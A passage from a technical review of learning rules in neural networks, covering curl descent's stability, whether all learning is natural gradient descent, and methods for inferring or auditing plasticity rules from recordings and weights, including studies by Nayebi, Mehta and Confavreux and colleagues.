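Strengthening the inhibitory connection lowers A's activity in proportion to f_I, which slows the growth of the excitatory connection by an amount proportional to f_E · f_I. Strengthening the excitatory connection raises A's activity, which speeds up the growth of the inhibitory connection by the same amount. The cross-derivatives are equal in size and opposite in sign, as in the two-weight network.

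The mismatch disappears if the inhibitory neurons receive no external input, because f_I is then zero. A tester therefore can't tell from the Hebbian learning rule alone whether a potential exists, because that also depends on the circuit's wiring and on which neurons the input reaches.

### Two networks with the same output

When the target s is 1, the weight pairs (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) both multiply to 1, so both networks reproduce their input with zero error. However, learning affects them differently after a small disturbance.

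Let e = 1 − w₁w₂ be the error. Under gradient flow, the equations above give

de/dt = −(w₁² + w₂²) · e

Any error shrinks, at both solutions. With the reversed sign, the equation becomes

de/dt = −(w₂² − w₁²) · e

Learning in w₁ still reduces the error, with a strength of w₂², but learning in w₂ now increases it, with a strength of w₁². The error shrinks if w₂ is larger in magnitude than w₁ and grows if w₂ is smaller. The eigenvalues of the learning equations express this result as the rates at which small disturbances grow (if positive) or die away (if negative).

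| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output | Eigenvalues, gradient flow | Eigenvalues, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | x | 0 and −4.25 | 0 and −3.75 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 0 and −4.25 | 0 and +3.75 |

The zeros arise because the weights can move along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 without changing the output, so the movement produces no error that would reverse it.

A tester cannot distinguish these two networks while they are frozen, because their outputs are identical for every input. Switching learning on is not enough, because neither network changes when the error is exactly zero. The tester has to either disturb the weights slightly while learning is on and observe what happens, or calculate the eigenvalues, which requires knowing both the weights and the rule.

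The disturbance would move the weights from (2, 0.5) to one of two other solutions, both stable and correct. The reversed rule keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights can only move around a circle. If the disturbance makes the output slightly too large, they move to (0.5, 2), and on the way the output grows to 2.125 times the correct value. If it makes the output slightly too small, they move to (−0.5, −2), and the output passes through −2.125 times the correct value. Accuracy tests before the disturbance and well after it would both pass, although the network would have been badly wrong in between.

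Some starting points never lead to a solution. A circle with w₁² + w₂² below 2 does not meet the curve w₁w₂ = 1 at all. From (0.5, 0.5), gradient flow goes to (1, 1), but the reversed rule circles forever while the loss swings between about 0.28 and 0.78. (Ninou and colleagues put the dividing circle at w₁² + w₂² = s, but their equations place it at 2s.)

The reversed rule can also succeed where gradient flow fails. Starting from (−2, 2), gradient flow takes the weights to (0, 0), where the output stays at zero. This point is a saddle, a flat point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. From the same starting point, the reversed rule takes the weights around the saddle to about (0.36, 2.81), which is a correct solution.

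### Larger networks

The small network has only one hidden neuron, so reversing it reverses the whole hidden layer. In larger linear networks, Ninou and colleagues could reverse any fraction of the neurons. They used random matrix theory, which predicts the eigenvalues of very large matrices with random entries, to find when the zero-error solutions stop being stable.

Whether the solutions stay stable depends strongly on the compression ratio, the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden neurons. When the reversed connections lead into the hidden layer, the solutions lose stability once this ratio exceeds about 0.3, so the network needs more than three hidden neurons per input. The fraction of reversed neurons makes little difference in this case. It matters much more when the reversed connections lead from the hidden layer to the output, where the solutions stay stable only if at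 most half of the connections are reversed.

The two-weight equations suggest why extra hidden neurons help. How strongly each layer's learning affects the error depends on the weights in the other layer. With many hidden neurons per input, ordinary learning in the output weights is strong enough to overcome reversed learning in the layer below.

In simulations of networks with 220 input and hidden neurons, reversal beyond these limits in the connections into the hidden layer made the weights wander chaotically, and performance collapsed. With too much reversal in the output connections, the test error often stayed low even though the original solutions were unstable. When Ninou and colleagues started such a network about 10⁻¹⁵ away from a solution, the error spiked and then fell again as the weights found another solution, much like the move from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2). A monitor that sampled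 accuracy only occasionally could miss the spike. The researchers suspect that this recovery depends on the network having a single output, so it may not carry over to a classifier with ten outputs.

These simulations also rescaled the weights to their original overall size after every pass through the data, for numerical stability. Rescaling limits the values the weights can take, so the chaos is a property of the rule and the rescaling combined.

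In some non-linear networks, reversal made learning faster. In a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 1,010 weights, reversing the rule for a single output weight made learning faster than gradient descent when there were at least 500 training examples. The advantage shrank as the rule was reversed for more output weights, but some of it remained with half of them reversed. It disappeared when the teacher was too complex for either method to learn well. The speed-up persisted without rescaling, and a weaker one appeared with another common type of unit.

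The likely reason is that a temporary rise in the loss lets the weights escape from saddles. But curl descent was compared with plain gradient descent. Engineers often add momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and also helps in flat regions, so it is unclear whether curl descent would beat the methods they use.

### Whether all learning is gradient descent

Many researchers think the gradient is central to any successful learning. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* calls the case for it "open-and-shut" because no alternative has displaced gradient descent in the best models. That is good evidence about how to train large networks, but weak evidence about what a particular local rule is doing. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* adds some biological support, reporting that networks trained by gradient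 descent reproduced changes in monkeys' visual cortex after the animals learned to recognise objects. Its discussion allows that the brain may use a different mechanism, and because different mechanisms can produce the same result (degeneracy), the match doesn't settle whether it does.

Some local rules do have known objectives. Under Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja published in 1982, a single neuron learns the direction in which its inputs vary most. The rule combines Hebbian strengthening with a decay that brings the length of the weight vector to one. For two uncorrelated inputs with variances c₁ and c₂, the average updates are

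dw₁/dt = c₁w₁ − (c₁w₁² + c₂w₂²) · w₁

dw₂/dt = c₂w₂ − (c₁w₁² + c₂w₂²) · w₂

The cross-derivatives are −2c₂w₁w₂ and −2c₁w₁w₂, which differ unless the variances are equal. Oja's rule therefore fails the cross-derivative test, as curl descent does. Yet once the weight vector has length one, learning steadily increases the variance of the neuron's output. A rule that fails the test is not plain gradient flow, but it can still have an objective.

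Similarity matching extends this approach to a layer of neurons. Pehlevan, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?*, start from the requirement that similar inputs should produce similar outputs. They write this as a loss, the squared difference between the similarity of two inputs and the similarity of their outputs, summed over all pairs. From this loss they derive two local rules, a Hebbian rule for the connections from the input and an anti-Hebbian rule for the inhibitory connections within the layer.

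Such a derivation gives a tester a known correct answer: the principal subspace, the few directions that capture most of the variation in the data. Standard linear algebra can compute it independently for comparison. But even here the objective alone doesn't guarantee that learning settles. The input weights move downhill on a function of both sets of weights while the inhibitory weights move uphill on it, so the cross-derivatives again have opposite signs. Pehlevan and colleagues show that the correct solution is stable only if the inhibitory weights learn fast enough relative to the input weights. In *Similarity Matching Networks*, Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2025) prove that a version with well-separated learning speeds reaches the best solution from almost every random start, assuming two conjectures that they support with simulations.

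Richards and Kording (2023) argue more generally, in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, that small changes improve performance only if they correlate with the gradient of some measure of performance. This must be true for small enough steps, because the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each weight's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The argument is also compatible with curl descent. In the two-weight network, the reversed rule reduces the loss wherever its updates correlate positively with the downhill direction, which is wherever w₂ is larger in magnitude than w₁.

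Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, go further and prove that any rule that steadily reduces a loss is a form of natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent has the form

dw/dt = −M⁻¹ ∇L

Here w is the list of all weights, ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, and M is a metric, a matrix that defines distance between sets of weights. M must be symmetric and positive definite, so that the distance between any two different sets of weights is positive. Changing M changes which direction is steepest.

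The proof constructs M from the update itself. Let g be the update and y the downhill direction, −∇L. If the loss is falling, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, so yᵀg is positive, and one can choose

M = yyᵀ / (yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where the vectors uᵢ span all the directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying M by g removes the second term and leaves y, so g = M⁻¹y, as required.

This is consistent with the absence of a potential, which rules out only gradient flow with ordinary, fixed distances. Near (0.5, 2), the reversed rule's update is about 28 degrees from the downhill direction, so a suitable metric exists there, and under it curl descent is natural gradient descent on the ordinary squared error. Near (2, 0.5), the angle is about 152 degrees, so the loss rises and no such metric can exist.

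### Rules that sometimes raise the loss

Shoji and colleagues try to include cases where the loss rises temporarily. They call a rule effective if, from any moment, the loss is always lower after some fixed time m. The average loss over the next period of length m then falls steadily, and the theorem applies to that average.

In the two-weight network, this extension works from some starting weights but not others. If the weights start near (2, 0.5) with the output too large by 0.001, the loss rises, peaks and falls below its starting value after about 4.3 units of time, so a longer window covers this path. With an initial error of a millionth, this takes about 8 units. The required window grows without limit as the start approaches the unstable solution, so no single window covers every start. No window works from (0.5, 0.5), where the weights circle forever. Averaged over a complete cycle,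 the loss after a delay m equals the current loss, so the delayed loss can't always be lower. Ninou and colleagues make the same objection, citing these cycles. They saw no such failure in their larger networks when only a minority of output connections had the reversed sign, but they can't rule it out for unusual starting weights.

Shoji and colleagues only conjecture that their result holds for every sequence of updates that brings overall improvement. Even where they have proved it, the theorem is of limited use to a tester. It assumes that the loss falls, which is what the tester wants to establish, and the metric comes from updates the tester must already know. If the loss rises temporarily, the tester would also have to run the rule forward to calculate the averaged loss.

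A temporary rise in the loss is not necessarily a fault. *Contrastive learning in tunable dynamical systems* (2026) describes local rules whose updates sometimes point uphill but point downhill on average, so the loss falls overall despite occasional sharp rises. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) shows that a learner planning many steps ahead should sometimes accept a higher loss to leave a poor local minimum. A test that required the loss to fall at every check would reject such rules, while a test that put no limit on rises could accept a network that circles forever. The specification therefore needs to state how large a rise is acceptable and how long it may last.

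A steadily falling loss can guarantee that learning settles even when the learning rotates. *Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning* (Niu, Bi and van Wyk, 2026) constructs a rule with three outputs under which the error spirals towards zero, shrinking at a rate α while turning at a rate Ω. The squared error falls at every moment whatever the value of Ω, so the learning still converges, which is what matters to a tester. Near the solution, the eigenvalues are −α ± iΩ. Gradient flow with a smooth metric can't have complex eigenvalues at a stable solution, so the metric that Shoji and colleagues construct can't extend smoothly to the solution itself.

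*Coercivity and Local Convergence of Physical Learning in Linear Circuits* (McGinnis, Li and Mori, 2026) proves convergence for Coupled Learning, an existing local rule that follows no apparent loss function. The rule trains a network of adjustable resistors by comparing two states. The output voltage is free in the first state, and the trainer holds it slightly closer to the target in the second. Each resistor then changes its conductance according to the difference between its own squared voltage drops in the two states.

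The proof tracks a weighted version of the squared error. One part of its rate of change always reduces it. Another part can increase it, but depends on the cube of the error and so is too small to matter close to a solution. McGinnis and colleagues show that the error then decays exponentially if the circuit meets a condition on how its voltage drops respond to changes at the output. The condition can fail in a symmetric, kite-shaped circuit, but it holds at every solution for almost every choice of target. The result covers only training that starts close enough to a solution.

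## Identifying the learning rule from recordings of 1,056 networks

Every check on curl descent, such as calculating its eigenvalues, requires knowing the learning rule. Neuroscientists rarely know which rule a brain circuit uses, and a tester who receives a trained network from someone else may have only that person's claim about which rule was used. The alternative is to infer the rule from how the network changed as it learned.

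Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, trained 1,056 artificial networks, each with one of four learning rules, and then trained classifiers to identify the rule from measurements of the network. Their best classifier was right more than 99% of the time. But all four rules rely on an error signal from a loss function. The study left out pure Hebbian learning and did not test STDP, so it does not show that those rules can be identified the same way.

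### The networks and the measurements

Two of the four rules, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (SGDM) and Adam, use backpropagation. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. The other two rules are feedback alignment, which uses fixed random feedback weights, and information alignment, in which the feedback weights are also learned.

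The networks learned four tasks: sorting photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 classes, learning from the same photographs without labels, sorting sound recordings into 794 classes, and classifying CIFAR-10 images. The task without labels used SimCLR, a method that trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of one image. Nayebi and colleagues used six architectures for each of the first three tasks and four smaller ones for CIFAR-10, which makes 22 combinations of task and architecture. Training each combination with four learning rules and 12 settings of batch size and random seed produced 1,056 networks.

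Nayebi and colleagues measured the weights, activations and layer-wise activity change in each layer. The weights stand in for the strengths of biological synapses, and the activations for firing rates. Layer-wise activity change is how strongly a layer's output responds to a small change in its input, and it stands in for experiments that stimulate one neuron and record from another. They reduced these measurements to 45 summary statistics, such as the mean, median and variance, then dropped any that grew without limit during training, which left 24. Each classifier received the statistics at 21 points in training and a label for the layer's position (early, middle or deep), but not the architecture or the loss function.

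### How often the classifiers were right

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With all 24 statistics, the classifiers identified each rule this often:

| True rule | Linear classifier | Small neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 41.9% | 58.2% | 99.5% |
| SGDM | 48.5% | 50.8% | 99.8% |
| Information alignment | 77.3% | 63.1% | 99.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 53.0% | 71.3% | 99.9% |

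A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics. The gap between it and the linear classifier suggests that the rules leave distinct traces, but that no simple weighted sum of the statistics separates the rules.

Nayebi and colleagues say that the classifiers tended to confuse Adam with SGDM more than they confused the two alignment rules with each other. They attribute this to Adam and SGDM using the same gradient and differing mainly in step size, which is harder to detect than a difference in direction. The small neural network's errors fit this explanation well. It classified 21.0% of Adam examples as SGDM and 26.4% of SGDM examples as Adam, while the corresponding error rates between the alignment rules were 11.6% and 9.0%. The linear classifier's errors fit less well, because its most common mistake was classifying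 Adam as information alignment, which it did for 30.1% of Adam examples.

The 99% figure probably overstates how well the random forest would do on an unfamiliar network. Each example is one layer, and *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* reports 20,736 of them in its appendices. When a quarter of the layers are set aside for testing, the training set can still contain other layers from the same network, or layers from a network that differs only in its random seed.

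Tests that held out whole groups of networks are more informative. When Nayebi and colleagues excluded one architecture from training and tested the random forest on it, accuracy fell only slightly. Unfamiliar combinations of batch size and data order also made little difference. Accuracy dropped more for some unfamiliar tasks. It was lowest on SimCLR, which used a new kind of loss function, and on CIFAR-10, where both the task and the architectures were new.

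The classifier might also have been detecting how well each network had learned. One of the paper's peer reviewers raised this concern in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020) and asked for a comparison of networks with exactly the same accuracy. Nayebi and colleagues replied that SGDM and information alignment reach similar accuracy on ImageNet in one family of architectures, yet the classifiers separated them easily. This is good evidence against the concern for that pair, but the classifiers could still have identified feedback alignment by its performance.

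Step size may also confound the comparison between feedback alignment and SGDM. According to the appendices, feedback alignment ran with the Adam optimiser, so part of the difference may come from Adam. Comparing feedback alignment with Adam avoids this problem, and the random forest almost never confused the two.

### Why the result does not extend to STDP

Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian learning because it has no mechanism to stabilise the weights and readily fails to train deep networks. They note that information alignment includes a Hebbian component, but that component adjusts the feedback weights, while the forward weights still learn from an error signal. A classifier's success at recognising information alignment is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a network whose forward weights follow a Hebbian rule. Another NeurIPS reviewer expected many researchers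 to want a test of Hebbian against gradient-based rules, which the paper lacks.

A classifier trained on four learning rules can only output one of those four, so it would misclassify a network trained with STDP, which is not among them.

Adding STDP-trained networks to the collection would not be enough, because they differ from the others in more than the rule. For example, the soft-bounded rule on Podobas's telemetry chip keeps every weight between 0 and 1. A classifier could tell such a network from one trained with Adam by its lack of negative weights, without detecting anything about spike timing. A more convincing test would change only the rule and keep the architecture, weight limits, inhibition and thresholds the same. Diehl and Cook's four versions of STDP, which reached similar accuracy, would be a good starting point.

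### Few neurons and noisy measurements

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny share of the neurons in a brain area, and their measurements are noisy. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues measured a random subset of units in one architecture, ResNet-18, and added random noise to each. They then used the random forest to distinguish feedback alignment from information alignment, so guessing would be right half the time. The smallest subset was 0.003% of the units, which they compare to recording several hundred neurons in visual cortex.

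| Measurement | All units, no noise | All units, most noise | 0.003% of units, no noise | 0.003% of units, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 89% | 70% | 74% | 52% |
| Activations | 86% | 77% | 84% | 82% |
| Layer-wise activity change | 95% | 88% | 44% | 48% |

Activations are the least informative of the three under perfect conditions, but poor conditions reduce their usefulness far less. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, give a likely reason. In many models of learning, the quantities that predict performance are averages over a population of neurons, and a modest sample is enough to estimate an average. They also warn that tracking how similar the activity is for different inputs is not generally enough to predict performance during learning without some information about the plasticity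 rule and the network's outputs.

A few measurements taken every 25 passes through the data worked about as well as many taken every 5 passes. A random forest trained on one third of the learning period did worse on the other two thirds. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that recording several hundred neurons at widely spaced times during learning may be enough to identify a learning rule in the brain. One NeurIPS reviewer called this a stretch, which seems fair because the comparison included only four related rules. An animal also starts a task with a brain already shaped by evolution and experience, whereas the networks started from random weights.

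### Comparing predicted and observed changes in activity

A classifier also needs training examples with known learning rules, which nobody has for a brain. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, avoid needing such examples by calculating how activity should change under each candidate rule and comparing these predictions with the observed changes.

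Portes and colleagues designed their method for experiments in which a monkey moves a cursor through a brain–machine interface. The experimenter chooses the decoder, the set of weights that turns neural activity into cursor movement, and can change it partway through so that the animal has to learn again. Portes and colleagues simulated these experiments with recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, and compared supervised with reinforcement learning.

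Under the supervised rule, each neuron receives the cursor error through a matrix M, the network's internal estimate of how much each neuron affects the cursor. The reinforcement rule adds random noise to the neurons and strengthens activity that raised the reward, using an eligibility trace to link that activity to the later reward. It does not need M. If the noise is independent and equally strong in every neuron, the average update follows the true gradient, which depends on the actual decoder.

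A small example shows why this lets us tell the rules apart. Suppose only neuron A moves the cursor, so the decoder weights for neurons A and B are (1, 0), but M is (0.6, 0.8), which wrongly gives B most of the credit. If the cursor falls short, reinforcement learning will on average push activity in the direction (1, 0), and supervised learning in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the observed change is (0.5, 0.8), its cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) is about 0.53 with the reinforcement prediction and 0.996 with the supervised one, so supervised learning is clearly the better explanation.

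In a recurrent network, activity at one moment also shapes activity at the next. Portes and colleagues therefore fit an equation that predicts each step of activity from the one before, once for trials before learning and once for trials after it. The difference between the two equations is the observed change. They measure how similar it is to the change predicted under each learning rule, averaged over the activity patterns that occurred.

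The method works only if the experimenter knows the decoder and if the supervised learner's M differs enough from it. If M matches the decoder, supervised and reinforcement learning predict the same change. When Portes and colleagues let M improve during training, they could identify supervised learning early on but not later. The method also failed for reinforcement learning when strong feedback from the cursor dominated the activity, and for supervised learning when the noise was confined to very few dimensions. The experimenter does not have to know M in advance, because Portes and colleagues could estimate it from activity recorded before the decoder changed.

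Both rules are local if local rules can use broadcast signals, and the reinforcement rule is a three-factor rule. The study is therefore closer to local learning than Nayebi and colleagues' comparison. But reward-modulated STDP, as Podobas implements it, builds its eligibility trace from spike timing instead of added noise, so its average update isn't guaranteed to follow the gradient. A tester would need to derive a separate prediction for it. Portes and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and expect that real experiments may need long recordings from large populations.

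### Estimating the formula of the rule

Some researchers estimate the rule itself instead of choosing from a list. In *Inferring learning rules from distributions of firing rates in cortical neurons*, Lim, McKee and colleagues (2015) used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects. Brunel, a co-author, describes the data in his slides as responses to 125 new and 125 familiar images in each session. Most neurons responded less on average to familiar images than to new ones, but their strongest response to a familiar image exceeded their strongest response to a new one.

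Lim and colleagues assumed a Hebbian-type rule in which the effects of the sending and receiving neurons' firing rates multiply. They worked out how the rule must depend on the receiving neuron's rate to turn the responses to new images into the responses to familiar ones. The inferred rule weakens synapses when the receiving neuron fires slowly and strengthens them when it fires fast. The threshold between the two is higher for neurons whose rates are higher and more variable. Networks that used the inferred rule learned stably. The result depends on the assumed circuit and family of rules, so it estimates the details of a Hebbian rule but does not test whether the rule is Hebbian.

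Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, allow a much wider range of formulas. They write the change in a weight as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the sending activity x, the receiving activity y and the current weight w:

Δw = Σ θ · xᵃ yᵇ wᶜ

The powers a, b and c run from 0 to 2, which gives 27 terms, each with its own coefficient θ. Oja's rule, for example, has a coefficient of 1 for xy, −1 for y²w and 0 for the rest. A fourth factor can represent reward. To estimate the coefficients, Mehta and colleagues run a model network with a trial formula, compare its activity or choices with the recorded ones, and use backpropagation through time to adjust the coefficients. Backpropagation is used only to find the rule, which can itself be entirely local.

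In simulations, this method recovered Oja's rule from neural activity, and it remained accurate with only half of the neurons recorded. With few neurons and a lot of noise, it no longer found a short formula, and several wrong terms kept substantial coefficients.

Mehta and colleagues applied the method to 18 fruit flies choosing between two odours that led to rewards with different probabilities. A formula with a term for the current synaptic weight explained the flies' choices better than one without it (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵). It also did better on data not used in the fit. The term's coefficient was negative, so the weights drift back towards zero, which would make the flies gradually forget. Another comparison favoured rules that use the difference between actual and expected reward, but less convincingly (p = 0.067).

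An estimated rule can match behaviour well and still be wrong. In one simulation, the fitted formula accounted for the yes-or-no choices well, explaining 84% of the deviance, but its weights matched the true ones poorly, with an R² of 0.41 (1 would be perfect). For a different rule, the fit explained only 34% of the deviance, yet the R² was 0.96. More data did not reliably help. When Mehta and colleagues lengthened a simulated experiment from 240 to 960 trials, the deviance explained rose from 62% to 74%, but the R² for the weights fell from 0.78 to 0.53.

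They attribute this partly to overfitting and partly to what they call sloppiness, meaning that the data barely constrain some coefficients. For instance, if x is always 0 or 1, x and x² are equal, so no amount of such data can show which one belongs in the formula. They suspect that unlimited, sufficiently varied data would identify a single rule, although different rules can also produce the same function.

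STDP is harder to fit this way because the method needs smooth derivatives, which spikes don't have. Mehta and colleagues suggest smoothing the spikes into firing rates, but that would remove the precise timing that distinguishes STDP from other Hebbian rules. They also suggest using a search method that needs no derivatives, such as an evolutionary algorithm. Earlier work they cite estimates plasticity rules directly from spikes, so the obstacle is specific to this method.

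A more recent approach does not assume a formula for the learning rule. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data using neural networks* (2025) trains a neural network to predict how an animal's decision weights change after each trial, and checks the method on simulated learners with known rules. Because the method is more flexible, a wrong assumption about the formula is less likely to distort the result. But the estimated rule is itself a neural network, so someone still has to work out what it does. It also describes changes in a decision strategy, which may not correspond to changes at individual synapses.

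### What an auditor of an artificial network still needs

An auditor with full access to an artificial network can skip most of this. The rule is in the source code, and the auditor can record every weight without noise. If the training run is reproducible, the auditor can start from saved weights, apply the rule to the same inputs, and check whether the result matches the next saved weights.

Fitting a formula is still useful when hardware may not follow the written rule exactly, and it is much easier when the weights are visible. Under Podobas's rule, each increase in a weight should equal 0.04 · x · (1 − w), where x is now the sending neuron's trace. Dividing each recorded increase by x(1 − w) should always give 0.04. If the weights move in steps of 1/32, however, the pairing worked out earlier (a weight near 0.3 and spikes 3 ms apart) gives a ratio of either 0 or about 0.07. This would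 show the auditor that the chip's effective rule differs from the written one, even if the two agree on average.

An auditor who has only saved weights from different points in training could use a classifier like the one built by Nayebi and colleagues, provided that its training examples include the rule in question. When every unit can be read without noise, weights and layer-wise activity changes give better results than activations, which Nayebi and colleagues recommend to neuroscientists.

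A simpler check uses quantities that a rule keeps constant. In the two-weight network from the discussion of curl descent, gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, while the reversed rule keeps w₁² + w₂² constant. With a target of 1 and starting weights of (0.5, 1.5), gradient flow ends at about (0.644, 1.554) and the reversed rule at about (0.707, 1.414). Both final networks reproduce their input perfectly, but an auditor who has the starting weights can tell which rule produced each network.

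Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, find a similar quantity that stays constant under gradient flow in a class of linear recurrent networks. When they added random errors to the training targets, this quantity drifted while the network's function stayed almost the same. Drift can therefore indicate that training departed from pure gradient flow, although real training will cause a small drift anyway because it takes finite steps.

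Correctly identifying the learning rule doesn't establish that it caused the behaviour. In Illing and colleagues' spiking network, for example, STDP trained only the readout, so an auditor who identified the rule would still need an ablation to find out how much of the accuracy came from it.

An auditor who knows the rule still needs to watch the network learn. Ger and Barak constructed two networks with the same activity and the same outputs, even with noise added to the input. Once both began learning the same task by gradient descent, their outputs diverged, and only one got stuck for a while. The networks differed in properties of their weights that affect learning but not current behaviour. An auditor can look for such differences by copying the network, switching learning on in the copy, and giving it the kind of input the network will receive in use.

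## Thousands of plasticity rules that pass the same tests

An auditor who doesn't know which rule trained a network might try to infer it from the network's behaviour. This identifies the rule only if few rules could have produced that behaviour. Basile Confavreux, Tim Vogels and their colleagues searched for rules that would keep a simulated piece of cortex working normally, and they found thousands. This degeneracy limits what a test of behaviour can establish about the rule behind it.

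### How the search works

In *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) simulated networks of 4,096 excitatory and 1,024 inhibitory neurons. Each neuron had a 10% chance of connecting to any other. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons each connected to both kinds, so there were four types of connection. Each type had its own learning rule, and all four rules ran at once.

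The search starts from a formula flexible enough to cover many versions of STDP:

when the sending neuron fires, w changes by η · (α + κ · y)

when the receiving neuron fires, w changes by η · (β + γ · x)

As in Podobas's rule, x and y are fading traces of the sending and receiving neurons' recent spikes. The learning rate η is fixed. The terms α and β apply at every spike, regardless of the other neuron's activity, while κ and γ set the effect of spike timing. If γ is positive and κ is negative, the formula gives ordinary STDP. If both are positive, two spikes close together strengthen the synapse in either order. Each rule has six parameters (α, β, κ, γ and a time constant for each trace), so the four rules have 24 in total.

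Confavreux and colleagues call their method filter simulation-based inference. They first draw all 24 parameters at random from fixed ranges and simulate a network with the resulting rules for two minutes. Every simulation has new random wiring and a random input rate, so rules can't pass just because they suit one particular network. They then take 15 measurements of the network's activity and weights.

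Next, they train a separate neural network to estimate how probable each combination of parameters is, given a set of measurements. They use it to draw new rules that are likely to give average firing rates between 1 and 50 spikes per second, and simulate those. Each later round adds another requirement, starting with the easiest to meet. As well as discarding failures, the method learns where in the 24-dimensional space the successful rules lie and draws new candidates from there.

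A set of rules passes if it meets four requirements. The firing rates must stay within the range above. The weights must settle, with fewer than 10% of them at zero or at the maximum. Each neuron must fire irregularly, and the neurons must not all fire in step. The last two requirements are based on recordings from real cortex.

None of the first 10,000 random sets of rules passed. By the end of the fourth round, more than half of the new candidates did. The search took about 200,000 simulations, and Confavreux and colleagues estimate that random sampling would have needed about 100 million. They ran a second search in which small neural networks served as the learning rules for the connections onto excitatory neurons. These rules could also depend on the current weight, the receiving neuron's voltage and the activity of neighbouring synapses. Again, more than half of the final candidates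 passed.

Such searches will probably come to need less computation. In *Multifidelity Simulation-Based Inference for Computationally Expensive Simulators*, Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025) train first on simplified simulations that take little compute. On tasks that included a network with synaptic plasticity, their approach needed up to 100 times fewer full simulations.

Some networks in the search also met a requirement in an unintended way. They passed one test of irregular firing because a small group of neurons fired at unrealistically high rates, but they failed a second test of the same property. Other networks passed the second test but failed the first. Confavreux and colleagues therefore used several measurements for each property, a sensible precaution whenever a specification reduces a behaviour to a number.

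### Passing the tests does not identify the rule

The successful rules differ in form. For connections between excitatory neurons, they include both Hebbian rules and anti-Hebbian ones, which weaken a synapse where a Hebbian rule would strengthen it. Some of these opposite rules produce nearly identical network activity.

Real recordings may also be consistent with many different plasticity rules. In *Memories by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) compared their spiking networks with the responses to familiar and new images from which Lim and colleagues had inferred a Hebbian rule. Rules from whole regions of the parameter space reproduced aspects of those data. A classifier like Nayebi and colleagues' would hide this ambiguity.

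Testing a single synapse to identify the rule may not show how that rule affects a network. Neuroscientists often run such tests by making the two connected neurons fire a set interval apart and measuring how much the synapse changes. Confavreux and colleagues found no apparent link between a rule's results in this pairing test and its ability to produce plausible network activity. Some rules had very different effects on a network despite nearly identical test results, while others had similar effects despite visibly different results.

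One reason, judging from the formula, is that a pairing contains one spike from each neuron, so the total change always includes the sum α + β and the test can't separate α from β. For example, two rules for a synapse from an inhibitory neuron to an excitatory one could both have κ = γ = 1 and time constants of 20 ms, with α = −0.2 and β = 0 in rule A, and α = 0 and β = −0.2 in rule B. Both rules change the weight by the same amount at every spike interval. At 10 ms, that amount is η × (0.607 − 0.2), or about 0.41η.

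In a working network, the two neurons usually fire at different rates. If the sending neuron fires r₁ times a second and the receiving neuron r₂ times, independently of each other, the weight changes at an average rate of

η · (α · r₁ + β · r₂ + 0.04 · r₁ · r₂)

The 0.04 comes from the two timing terms, each multiplied by its time constant of 0.02 seconds. Suppose the inhibitory neuron fires 10 times a second and the excitatory neuron twice. Under rule A, the weight falls by 1.2η per second, so inhibition weakens and the excitatory neuron can fire more. Under rule B, the weight rises by 0.4η per second, which suppresses the excitatory neuron further. Rule A stops changing the weight, on average, once the excitatory neuron reaches 5 spikes per second. Rule B has no target rate for the excitatory neuron, because whether the weight rises or falls depends only on how fast the inhibitory neuron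 fires.

Tests of a rule at a single synapse should therefore also use schedules in which one neuron fires more often than the other. Calculations of average change like this one don't always correctly predict which rules will work. When Confavreux and colleagues used them, many rules predicted to work failed in simulation, and several predicted to fail succeeded.

Many different rules can also teach a network the same task. In *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for rules in a 3,000-neuron model of the mouse primary visual cortex. The model has 17 types of neuron, and so 289 types of connection. Each rule is a sum of terms chosen from a list of 25, which are built from the two connected neurons' spikes, traces of those spikes and a reward prediction error. All connections use the same terms, but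 each type of connection has its own coefficients.

The network had to report whether an image differed from the one before, so guessing would be right half the time. It learned for 100 trials and was then tested with learning switched off. An evolutionary algorithm maintained 4,000 rules for 150 generations, removing poor performers and combining and altering the better ones. It scored the rules on accuracy, simplicity and four measures of how realistically the neurons fired. From the last generation, Ye and colleagues selected 70 rules that did well overall.

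| When the weight changes | Rules out of 70 | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At each spike of the sending neuron | 34 | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| At each spike of the sending neuron, scaled by the receiving neuron's trace | 5 | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| At each spike of the receiving neuron, scaled by the sending neuron's trace | 4 | 62.5% | 63.2% |
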